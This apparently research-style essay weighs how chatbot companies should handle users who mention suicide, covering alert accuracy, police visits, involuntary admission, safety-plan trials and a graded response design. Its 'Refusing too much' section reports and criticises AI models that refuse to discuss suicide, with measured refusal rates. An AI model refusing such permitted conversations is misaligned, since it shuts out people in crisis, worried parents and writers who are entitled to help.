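A refusal is worse than a banner whether or not the flag is right, because it denies the novelist help with the chapter and ends the conversation for a person in real distress. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off users in crisis may harm them. If so, B is small or negative for a refusal that offers nothing else.

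#### A stranger reads the messages

Human review reduces mistaken alerts, but the reviewer has to read the conversation to check each flag. At a PPV of 12%, about seven of every eight people whose messages a reviewer reads were flagged by mistake.

Those messages can be very private. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that teenagers' messages may reveal abuse, family conflict or sexuality, and that removing names is not enough protection.

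People objected to this kind of monitoring long before chatbots. MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015) describes the unease around early tools, including an app from the charity Samaritans that searched tweets for suicidal phrases. Facebook later introduced automated detection but, according to Advisory Board (2019), left out the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of personal health details.

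Nobody appears to have measured how much it harms users when reviewers read their conversations. The harm probably depends on whether users expect the review. A user who has named a trusted contact has at least had a chance to learn about the reviewers.

#### A mistaken message to a parent

Li and colleagues list what a false alarm can lead to for a teenager: family conflict, loss of privacy, stigma, coercive treatment, an unnecessary emergency referral or school discipline. These harms are all plausible, but the paper only argues that they could happen and doesn't report how often they do. The review found no published real-world trial that measured how appropriately people escalated language-model alerts about adolescents, or what happened to the adolescents afterwards.

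Such a study is now easier to do. The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026) reports that Meta's alerts cover chats on Instagram, Facebook and its virtual-reality platform, Horizon. Meta could ask a sample of alerted families a month later what the alert led to.

In an unsafe home, a correct alert can do as much damage as a mistaken one. A teenager may want to die because a parent is violent, or would throw them out for being gay, and the alert may go to that parent. Suppose a correct alert does 1 unit of good in 19 homes out of 20 and 10 units of harm in the other. Its average benefit would be 0.45 units, less than half of what it would be if every home were safe.

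Li and colleagues conclude that a model's output alone should never trigger a message to a caregiver. OpenAI and Meta both use human reviewers, who may notice that the parent is the problem, but only if the teenager has written about it.

An adult who chooses their own contact avoids most of this danger. But Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that if the chosen person doesn't accept the invitation, the strain on the relationship could make the user feel worse.

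### When the police arrive

Facebook has sent emergency services to users' homes for years. The company's 2018 account of its suicide prevention work describes a process introduced in 2017, in which software or another user flagged a post, a trained employee reviewed it, and Facebook could contact local authorities in serious cases.

MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reports about 100 such cases in the first month and 3,500 in a year, or roughly ten a day. That count covers only cases the software found. Meta's 19,000 referrals in 2025 may include cases that users reported, so the two figures don't show how fast the number of cases found by software has grown.

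Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the 3,500 as people "who needed help", but the company did not publish how many were in danger. According to Advisory Board, The New York Times reviewed four police reports and found signs that the programme did not always work as intended, though four reports are far too few to estimate an error rate.

The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes a false alarm involving Alicia Raimundo, who had attempted suicide years earlier but was not struggling when she posted song lyrics on Facebook. An acquaintance reported the post, and police spent two hours in her hotel room. Software could easily misread lyrics in the same way.

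A correct alert can save a life. Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026) describes a 25-year-old man in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh whose post appeared to show an attempt in progress. Meta alerted the police, who reached him within eight minutes and found him in critical condition. He recovered in hospital. In such a case, B is as large as it can be, and even a fairly high C would not justify waiting.

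The state's police say such alerts helped save 3,011 lives between January 2023 and May 2026. They did not report how many alerts they received or how many were false, and some of the 3,011 would probably have survived anyway.

#### How often helplines send help

The best data on emergency dispatches come from 988, whose counsellors can talk to the person before deciding. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed nearly two million calls to local crisis centres over four years. Counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of them. Among the 66,209 calls they judged to involve imminent risk, the outcomes were:

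| Outcome | Share of imminent-risk calls |
|---|---|
| Help sent with the caller's consent | 25.3% |
| Help sent without consent | 24.8% |
| Help sent, but nobody could find the person | 8.4% |
| No emergency dispatch | 41.5% |

Trained counsellors who thought someone was in imminent danger avoided sending emergency services about two times in five. They had alternatives that an automated alert lacks, such as agreeing on a safety plan.

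988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* states that over half of dispatches happen with the caller's consent. In the local centres' data, the share with recorded consent is 43%, or 50.6% if calls where nobody found the person are excluded.

Centres also seem to disagree about when to make a dispatch. In a 2007 sample from four of them, the share of calls that led to one ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of that range, but Drapeau quotes the helpline's conclusion that the centres' approaches differed substantially.

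Helplines also sometimes fail to send help when it is needed. Researchers who monitored calls to crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress, and counsellors sent emergency services to only six. In response, the helpline wrote guidelines for callers at imminent risk. None of these studies shows how many people who received an unwanted visit were about to attempt suicide, so the false alarm rate is unknown for helplines too.

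#### What a visit can do

988 Lifeline acknowledges that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people. The worst outcomes include police shootings. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* examined 10,615 people injured in American police shootings from 2015 to 2020. In 2,454 cases (23%), there were signs of a mental or behavioural health problem. Of those people, 67% died, compared with 52% of the others.

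That is about 270 deaths a year, but many of these encounters probably did not involve a welfare check. Without a count of all police visits to people in crisis, nobody can calculate the risk of a single visit.

Even a very small risk from police visits could matter, because so few flagged people would die by suicide in the following days. Suppose police visited everyone the earlier classifier flagged, and every visit to a real case prevented any suicide in the next week. At the one-in-10,000 weekly risk found among patients with near-daily suicidal thoughts, this would save about one life per 84,000 visits. If officers killed people at the same rate, they would cancel the gain, without counting injuries, arrests and distress.

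The calculation suggests that a statement of suicidal thoughts, even a true one, is a poor reason to send police without much stronger evidence of immediate danger. The calculation is very different for an attempt in progress, and no company sends police after every flag.

### Admission against the person's will

A police visit can end with the person being taken to a psychiatric ward. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a 2018 case in which a Facebook employee in Texas reportedly alerted Indian police to a young man's post. The officers who went to his home had the power to start involuntary psychiatric treatment.

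The harm of admission is hard to measure because doctors admit the patients who worry them most. If those patients later do badly, the cause could be their illness, the hospital stay or both. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found a way round this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Emergency doctors there take the next patient on the list, and some admit far more people than others, so two similar patients can have different chances of admission purely because of which doctor was free.

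Comparing such patients shows the effect of involuntary admission in "judgement calls", where some doctors would admit the patient and others would not. In the three months after the evaluation, admission raised the chance of suicide or a drug-related death by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It raised the chance of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Admitted patients also lost earnings and were more likely to end up in homeless shelters, which may explain part of the harm.

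These findings are preliminary and come from one county where doctors admitted 78% of the people they evaluated. Some patients were evaluated because they seemed dangerous to others, and the deaths include accidental ones. The results don't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit. But if the results hold up, B is negative for involuntary admission in borderline cases, which an ambiguous chat message is likely to produce.

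*Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of American veterans, points in a similar direction. Patients who had attempted suicide within the past day were less likely to make another attempt in the next 12 months if they were admitted. The study found no such difference for patients who had only suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days old. The researchers had to adjust statistically for how ill the patients were, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if chance had decided who was admitted.

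The veterans study also estimated that better targeting with a rule tailored to each patient could reduce suicide attempts by 16% and hospital admissions by 13%, according to U.S. Medicine's *No Benefit from Hospital Stay for Some Suicidal Veterans*.

*Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (Lundahl, 2025) argues that risk assessments themselves lead to admissions that don't help, because a clinician who has written "high risk" in the notes feels obliged to act. A flag from a chatbot company could have the same effect on an emergency doctor, though nobody has tested this.

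### Does fear of being reported keep people silent?

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% that it would lead to a forced hospital stay. These concerns are much more common than cases where counsellors send help without consent. In the local centres' data, that happened on about 0.8% of calls, or at most 1.1% if none of the people they couldn't find had agreed.

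The evidence that worry keeps people silent is mostly anecdotal. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary hold. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports that most of the Chicago social service providers interviewed would call 911 only as a last resort. Legha, a psychiatrist, argues in the opinion piece *Reconsidering calling 911* (2024) that police involvement leaves a shame that keeps people from seeking care again. In *The Problem With 988* (2024), Trans Lifeline, an advocacy group that also runs a hotline, describes a "pipeline" from hotlines to police and psychiatric wards.

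No published study seems to have tested whether chatbot users write less about suicide when they know the company may tell someone, but even a small effect would matter. If knowing this deterred one in ten of the people who would otherwise have written about a suicide plan, the earlier classifier would detect 81% of the original group instead of 90%. The deterred users would also miss the chatbot's supportive reply and the helpline banner, neither of which requires an alert.

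Correct alerts frighten people as well as false ones do, so this harm comes from the policy as a whole and is hard to include in C. A company could measure it by introducing alerts in some regions before others and comparing how often users in each mention suicide.

### Who bears more of the mistakes?

Li and colleagues warn that teenagers' slang, irony and memes may mislead a detector, and recommend testing detectors separately by age, language, gender identity and neurodevelopmental status. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of most users but 3% of a group whose ordinary jokes sound dark, members of that group are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

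Almost no one has measured how often this happens in chatbots. CMD-1's developers checked one subgroup, patients aged 18 to 21, and found a PPV of 70%, close to the overall 66%. They reported no results by gender, race or language. The youngest Cerebral patients in the study were 18, so the result is weak evidence about younger teenagers.

Even if error rates were equal, the harm would differ because C also varies between people. Saltz and Leibowicz note that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. In the study of police shootings, about a fifth of the people who showed signs of a mental health problem and whose race was known were Black, compared with roughly an eighth of the US population. If C equals B for one user but is three times B for another, the threshold for sending police is 50% for the first and 75% for the second.

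To address this, a company could choose actions whose harm varies less from person to person, such as asking a question or offering a helpline. Guessing each user's race would not be a fair solution.

### What a miss costs

The harms of false alarms have to be weighed against the risk of a death, which nobody can reverse. Laura Reiley has argued this publicly since learning how much her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had told ChatGPT. Rottenberg was living with her parents, who had found her a therapist and doctors, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Reiley told NPR that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would probably have reached the people around her, "and she might be alive today."

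In a family like this, an alert would seem to have a low C and an unusually good chance of helping. We can't know whether it would have helped Rottenberg, because she had hidden her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her and might have hidden them from ChatGPT too if she had known that her parents could hear about them.

ChatGPT had detected the suicidal thoughts, but Reiley complains that it never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide, which she says any good therapist would have done. Wilcox would like a trained person to be able to join such a conversation. That might help more than a banner and do less harm than an outside alert, because the user could correct a mistake on the spot.

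Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, but other bereaved families have sued AI companies. According to NPR, these families claim that chatbots led people to suicide or supported them in it. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones, and to direct people to real-world help, and that it has kept strengthening these responses.

The decision rule treats the company as a bystander deciding whether to step in. If the families' claims are right and the chatbot made the crises worse, the company has a stronger duty to act than the rule assumes. But the most direct remedy for that harm is to change what the chatbot writes, which does not require telling anyone about the user.

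Like the state laws, the lawsuits give companies a reason to set a low threshold for alerts, while a mistaken alert mainly harms the user and their family. Lundahl describes the same imbalance in psychiatry, where fear of complaints and litigation pushes clinicians towards admissions that protect the clinician more than the patient. Unless companies are also held responsible for mistaken alerts, a company that considers only the consequences for itself will alert parents and police on weaker evidence than its users would accept.

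## What can be offered to everyone without prediction?

A protection that every user receives doesn't require a company to judge who is in danger, so it avoids mistakes such as alerting the family of someone who isn't in danger. Psychiatrists have argued for using such protections in their own clinics, and researchers have tested several measures that a chatbot could partly copy.

### Universal precautions

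Nielssen and colleagues would give effective, harmless care to every psychiatric patient, not only those labelled "high-risk" for suicide. Hospital staff likewise wear gloves when they handle anyone's blood, because they can't tell by looking who carries an infection.

Pokorny's figures show how treating only high-risk patients can miss preventable suicides. If an intervention prevented one in five suicides in any group of patients, giving it only to the 803 high-risk men would have prevented six of the 67 deaths, or one for every 134 men treated. Giving it to all 4,800 would have prevented about 13, or one for every 358. Treating everyone would save more than twice as many lives but require six times as many treatments, so this approach best suits cheap measures.

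Nielssen and colleagues propose precautions including wards designed to leave few opportunities for a suicide attempt, community treatment for every patient in the weeks after discharge, and safety planning in emergency departments. They also want negligence claims to depend on the standard of care a service gave, since nobody could have known which patients would die. Courts could judge a chatbot company similarly, by how well it responded to everyone who mentioned suicide.

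The argument is weaker for chatbots in one respect, because most ChatGPT users are not at high risk of suicide. A precaution for all psychiatric inpatients still goes to people at high risk, since inpatients in a Danish study that Nielssen and colleagues cite died by suicide at 72 times the rate of the general community. The closest equivalent among chatbot users is the group who bring up suicide. A chatbot company therefore needs very light protections for all its users and fuller ones for anyone who raises the subject.

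### Guidelines without a risk score

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) took a similar position in its 2022 guideline on self-harm. Teismann and colleagues report that NICE tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home.

Risk assessment remains common in Britain. Lundahl suggests this may be because NICE's position is ambiguous, since it still expects treatment plans to include a "risk formulation", which covers much the same factors as the old scales.

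Without a score, clinicians can base care on what a patient needs. Spittal and colleagues found in their review that algorithms were too inaccurate to allocate treatment. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital after self-harm receive a needs assessment, treatment for any risk factors that can change, and aftercare that has been shown to work. A mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with an assessment of patients' needs and the severity of their suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues report that 35% fewer patients came back after another suicide attempt, though other changes at the service may explain part of the fall.

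#### Asking everyone still sorts people

American recommendations on asking every patient about suicide differ by setting. Spittal and colleagues report that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends screening all patients over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal thoughts. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which assesses preventive care, does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care. These positions are compatible because they concern different patients, and a positive answer is more likely to be right in a mental health clinic, where suicidal thoughts are more common. The task force also may not be advising against screening, since a panel may decline to recommend a test because there is too little evidence.

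Everyone gets the same question in universal screening, but the response depends on the answer, so screening produces false positives and misses like any other test. Teismann and colleagues warn that screening in places such as prisons and schools can give staff a false sense of security. They would rather give everyone in a high-risk group regular chances to talk about suicidal thoughts, along with information on coping and access to support.

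*It Works* (2016), a news article for clinicians, reports that screening every emergency patient nearly doubled the number whom staff identified as having thought about or attempted suicide. But identifying people helps only if something useful follows. In the Sona study, counsellors never reached most of the people who triggered an alert.

### Plans and phone calls

The ED-SAFE study (Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation) tested screening separately from the care that follows it. Eight American emergency departments began with usual care, then screened every patient, and finally added a safety plan and up to seven phone calls over the following year (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*). The researchers followed 1,376 patients who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the week before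 their visit.

| | Usual care | Screening | Screening, plan and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients followed | 497 | 377 | 502 |
| Attempted suicide within a year | 22.9% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Attempts per patient | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Deaths by suicide | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Screening alone made almost no difference. With the plan and calls, about one fewer patient attempted suicide for every 22 treated, and the number of attempts per patient fell by 30%. The study was far too small to show an effect on deaths.

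The screening result is weaker evidence against screening than it looks, because in every phase the researchers followed only patients whose medical records already mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The study therefore couldn't show whether screening helps the people whom staff would otherwise have missed.

The benefit of the full programme is uncertain too, because the researchers compared successive periods rather than randomly assigning patients. The unadjusted difference in how many patients attempted suicide is compatible with no effect, although the reduction was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the groups.

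Only 61% of patients took at least one call, and just 37% of those said they had received a written safety plan. The calls may therefore have mattered more than the plan, but Miller and colleagues could not separate their effects. They suggest that the voicemails and letters sent to people who didn't answer may also have helped.

#### A randomised trial after jail

In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) assigned people to groups at random, which avoided the problem of comparing successive periods. Their participants were awaiting trial in two American jails, and all had attempted suicide or had some intention of doing so in the past month. One group made a safety plan with a clinician before release and then received follow-up calls. Both groups were monitored for a year, with emergency referrals where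 necessary.

Among the 655 people who were released and followed, the safety-plan group had 42% fewer suicide events (attempts, preparations for an attempt, and suicide-related hospital stays) per year. But about the same share of each group had at least one event, 55% with the plan and 53% without it. The difference came mainly from people with many events. In the safety-plan group, 3.5% had ten or more in the year, compared with 8.6% of the others.

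The plan and calls therefore seem to have reduced repeated crises without preventing a first one after release. That is still a large benefit, and it makes sense because people can return to the plan in each crisis. It also suggests that a chatbot should bring up a safety plan again after first offering it.

Other studies of adults also support safety planning. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a pooled estimate that it reduces suicidal behaviour by 43%, with a plausible range of 20% to 59%. It also describes a trial in eight emergency departments in which more screening and safety planning together reduced suicides and suicide-related visits by 43%. The evidence for young people is weaker because the studies are smaller and less rigorous.

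Most of this research tested safety plans combined with human contact. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review, found that safety plans seem to work better as part of wider care than alone. That care is hard to sustain. According to *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*, the ED-SAFE programme needed so many resources that hospitals struggled to keep it going without research support.

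#### Letters and postcards

Brief contact after discharge is a cheaper option. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* found follow-up contact in ten of the programmes it examined, usually by phone but sometimes by letter, postcard or email. These programmes made between one and eleven contacts. Written messages included encouragement, coping strategies and reminders of a person's reasons for living.

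Miller and colleagues describe the results of letters and postcards as mixed. This evidence gives little reason to expect much from similar automated messages, though a chatbot could easily send them. The calls in ED-SAFE lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and most of the callers were psychologists.

#### Making the surroundings safer

Lundahl concludes that suicide prevention works best when it is broad, and gives the example of limiting access to means, both in hospitals and in society at large. This could work partly because many crises are short. If severe suicidal desire lasts an hour or two, an obstacle that delays someone for that long may be enough, and it protects people who have never told anyone how they feel.

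Teismann and colleagues recommend that emergency staff who have no time for a full safety plan at least discuss safer surroundings with the patient. They stress that the patient should take part in the decision, because acting without their agreement can damage trust. A chatbot can have a simple version of this conversation by asking whether the user could put some distance between themselves and anything that worries them, or ask someone to look after it for a while. It doesn't need to name any method.

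#### The base rate still matters

A universal measure can't raise a false alarm, but a low base rate still limits how much good it does per person. In ED-SAFE, 22.9% of patients receiving usual care attempted suicide within a year, and the programme reduced this by about a fifth. Suppose the same programme achieved the same relative reduction in groups at lower risk:

| Group | Attempt suicide without the programme | People treated per person spared an attempt |
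|---|---|---|
| ED-SAFE patients | 22.9% in one year | 22 |
| Outpatients with near-daily suicidal thoughts | 3.5% in two years | 143 |
| Outpatients who reported no such thoughts | 0.5% in two years | 1,000 |

Phoning 1,000 people for a year to prevent one of them from attempting suicide would be expensive. Showing a link on the screen costs almost nothing per person, so it could be worthwhile even if it helped far fewer than one user in 1,000.

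### Protections for every chatbot user

The simplest protection is to withhold information about suicide methods from everyone. The chatbot has to recognise requests for this information, but it doesn't have to work out whether the user is suicidal, curious or writing a novel. It will sometimes make mistakes, but they do little harm. A novelist loses a detail that the story probably doesn't need, but the refusal doesn't lead anyone to review their writing or contact their family.

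Withholding information about suicide methods is the closest a chatbot comes to limiting access to means. The comparison is loose because people can find information elsewhere more easily than they can get around a physical barrier, so results from hospitals can't show how many deaths a chatbot prevents this way. The stronger reasons for withholding the information from everyone are that this burdens users little and still protects people whom a classifier misses.

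A permanent link to help also requires no detection. Claude's banner appears only after a flag, but Anthropic has a helpline directory that anyone can open at any time. Koko's safety plan tool is also open to everyone, in nine languages. But users have to know that these pages exist. A small link in the chatbot's menu would make them easier to find, especially for someone who has never mentioned suicide in a chat.

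Anthropic's help page advises people to make a safety plan when they feel steadier, but a banner triggered by signs of distress will often offer it when they feel worst, so there is good reason to offer the plan before a crisis. *Universal Safety Planning for Suicide Prevention* (Cerel, Fruhbauerova and colleagues, 2024) studied a training course in which school staff made their own plans before any emergency. The study surveyed 201 participants about whether the course was acceptable and practical, so it doesn't show whether early plans prevent suicide attempts.

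#### Better instructions for every conversation

A company can also give the model instructions, in every conversation, for responding to suicidal users. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested this with eight models and more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A separate language model checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving inaccurate information. With no special instructions, 18% to 64% of replies to posts from a Reddit support forum had at least one fault, depending on the model.

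The researchers then told the models which signs of suicidal thinking a classifier had found in each Reddit post. This made four of the eight models worse and none significantly better. Some models engaged more with the user but recommended irrelevant resources or an excessive response.

Instructions developed with clinicians worked much better. They described how to acknowledge what the person had written, check on immediate safety and point to suitable support. Even without the classifier's findings, they reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). When the models received both the instructions and the findings, 2% to 3% of the replies to the Reddit posts were faulty.

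This result is promising for universal measures because most of the improvement came without telling the model who was at risk. But a language model scored the replies, and a reply that passes its checks may not comfort anyone. All the posts were supposed to be about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the test couldn't show whether the same instructions would make a chatbot ask about suicide in unrelated conversations, such as a request for a recipe.

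### When someone brings up suicide

Protections for people who mention suicide require detection, but the threshold can be low because a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than a kind question. If a user who has lost their job writes that their family would be better off without them, the chatbot can ask directly whether they are thinking about ending their life. If the remark was only about money, the user can say so.

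A review cited in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts, as people sometimes fear it could, and may reduce them. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly were consistently more effective than those that avoided it. Both findings concern people talking to people, but neither is a reason for a chatbot to avoid the word "suicide".

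Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which crisis services teach to members of the public. Someone trained in it asks a person about suicide, encourages them to accept help and directs them to it. One of the experts they consulted wondered whether chatbots could do this. This is a more realistic goal than therapy because people with no clinical training can learn the method.

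If a person says yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot can invite them to tell the story of what happened. Teismann and colleagues report that many suicidal patients want to talk about their thoughts in detail. In an early study, suicidal thoughts fell more after this kind of interview than after a standard risk assessment. Such interviews can take about ten minutes and don't require the listener to predict anything.

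#### Staying in the conversation

Judd and colleagues tested whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users to keep talking. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play suicidal clients and rate the replies of one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b. Each client disclosed a new risk factor in every message, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The raters judged that the model almost always showed empathy, but only 14% of its replies invited the client to say more.

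In a study of one model and five scripted clients, the model became less welcoming as the clients disclosed more. By the seventh message, it was about 16% as likely to invite further discussion as at the start. A person could easily conclude from this that they had said too much. Other chatbots may behave differently, but the fault is easy to test for and would not show up in a classifier's error rates.

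The wording of a reply also matters. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on about 2,000 messages and found that all five relied heavily on stock replies and handled indirect signs of risk poorly. A company can offer every user the same protection while tailoring the wording to what each user wrote. For example, a reply that mentions a user's lost job and worry about being a burden shows them that the chatbot is responding to their message.

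The chatbot can then offer to help with a safety plan. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that giving someone a helpline number is not the same as making a plan. In later conversations, a chatbot with memory could ask whether the plan had helped and update it if the user agreed. This would be a limited substitute for follow-up calls. Researchers would need to test it separately because the trials used human callers.

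### Do people follow a referral?

Claude's banner and the permanent link rest on the assumption that people who see a route to help will take it. The best evidence for that assumption comes from referrals supported by a person. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes a trial in which a crisis programme for young people and their families raised the share who received follow-up care from 76% to 92%. It also describes a study of veterans in which a safety plan and follow-up calls doubled the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

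Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on "warm handoffs", in which a clinician connects the patient directly to the next service. These worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. A banner is more like an electronic referral, so a company shouldn't expect it to match the results from emergency departments.

A chatbot could make its referrals to a helpline a little warmer by asking what makes the user reluctant to call, explaining what will happen when someone answers, or helping them write a first message. Some people fear that a call will bring the police, and an accurate account of the helpline's policy might reassure them.

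Companies could test this fairly easily. Anthropic, for example, could randomly show some flagged users the present banner and others the same banner with an offer to help them start the conversation. ThroughLine's helplines could then report how many people in each group made contact, without identifying them. Both groups would receive at least the protection they get now. If the banner alone led to almost no contacts, the company would know that it was relying too much on the banner.

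### A warning that everyone sees

A warning may become less effective if people see it often. Suppose a company lowers its threshold until the classifier catches 98% of real cases with 95% specificity per week. If errors were independent from week to week, 93% of regular users who are not suicidal would see at least one unneeded banner in a year. Many of them might have learned to close the banner without reading it by the time they needed it.

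A permanent link is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't interrupt anyone or imply that anything is wrong. Like an emergency exit sign in a cinema, it can be useful even if people usually ignore it. But a person in crisis may not think to look for the link, so it can't replace an active offer of help.

If people tire of crisis banners, a question in the chatbot's reply would suit weak signs of distress better than a banner. The question can fit the conversation, and a user who isn't suicidal can dismiss it in a few words. The company can then keep the banner for clearer signs, so that people see it less often and it is more likely to be relevant. Companies could check in their own data whether people tire of banners by comparing how often users open the first one they see and the tenth.

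### Refusing too much

Refusing to discuss suicide at all is also a universal measure, but a bad one. It shuts out people who want help, as well as parents worried about a child, students writing essays on prevention, and novelists. It hurts people in crisis the most, because a refusal may confirm their belief that nobody wants to hear about it.

Goel and colleagues measured how often models refuse or avoid responding to posts. Without special instructions, Phi-4-mini, a small model, did so for 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the set. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 10% to 19% and GPT-4o-mini for 3% to 7%, while the other five models rarely did. A high refusal rate is avoidable, and a company that builds a product on a small model should check for it.

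The experiment with the classifier's findings showed that fewer refusals do not guarantee better replies. But the clinicians' instructions reduced refusals in the models that refused most and reduced faults in the replies of nearly all the models.

The solution is to refuse the dangerous request and keep talking to the person. If someone in distress asks about a method, the chatbot can decline to describe it, say that it is concerned, and ask what has happened. A worried parent can get advice on how to start a conversation and make the home safer. A student can get statistics and an account of what prevents suicide, neither of which requires details of methods.

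A few requests will remain hard to judge, particularly fiction that may be about the writer. The chatbot can help write the character's feelings, leave out any suicide method and ask how the writer is doing. This works whether or not the story is invented, so it doesn't depend on a prediction.

### People who need more than a link

Universal measures are not enough for someone who has a plan for tonight. Such a person may need a human being straight away, and a company that gives every user the same link has done too little for them. A graded design deals with this by adding steps as the evidence becomes stronger, without taking the earlier protections away. One version could look like this:

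| Response | Who receives it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| No method information, a permanent help link, a safety plan on offer | Every user | None about the person |
| A supportive reply and a direct question | Anyone who mentions or hints at suicide | A weak sign |
| A helpline banner and help with making a plan | People who say yes or have written about it clearly | A clear statement |
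| A message to a contact the user has chosen | People who describe a plan or intent | A human reviewer's agreement |
| Emergency services | People in immediate danger | Strong evidence of an attempt in progress or about to happen |

The order follows from the decision rule, which requires a higher probability of being right for steps that do more harm when mistaken.

Much of this design's accuracy comes from the direct question, because it produces new evidence. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are real cases, and a low threshold flags 1,460 of them along with 50,000 other people. Only about 3% of the flags are right. The chatbot then asks everyone flagged whether they are having suicidal thoughts, and half of the real cases say yes, as do 1% of the others. That leaves 730 real cases and 500 false ones, so 59% of the people who say yes are real cases. These response rates are invented, but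 they show how one question could help more than a large improvement in the classifier.

The question also misses the 730 people who don't admit to suicidal thoughts, so the company should not record a no as proof of safety. These people would get nothing from a system that sends help only after a yes, but here they still have the supportive reply, the help link and a chatbot that will not describe methods. They can also change their answer later.

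Psychiatrists have defended graded care on similar grounds. Teismann and colleagues describe a "severity-based" approach, in which clinicians respond to a patient's current suicidal thoughts and behaviour and give more care when these are more serious. They compare this to the way doctors investigate chest pain without first estimating who will die. Goel and colleagues' instructions for chatbots apply the same idea, with separate guidance for ordinary distress, elevated concern and crisis.

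Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that grading by severity still leaves false positives and misses. These errors matter little when the extra care is a longer conversation or a safety plan, but a great deal when it is a step the person doesn't want.

Teismann and colleagues describe another way to decide whether to treat someone by force, which is to assess whether the person can still make their own decisions. A clinician checks whether the patient understands the situation, sees how it applies to them, can weigh the options and can state a consistent choice. Under this approach, a patient who has that capacity should not be treated by force, however high their apparent risk. The assessment is difficult and disputed even face to face, because hopelessness and severe emotional pain can distort a person's judgement.

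A classifier can't carry out such a test on a transcript, and a reviewer who only reads the messages would struggle too. So someone should talk to the user before a company sends help the user hasn't agreed to, unless an attempt seems to be under way.
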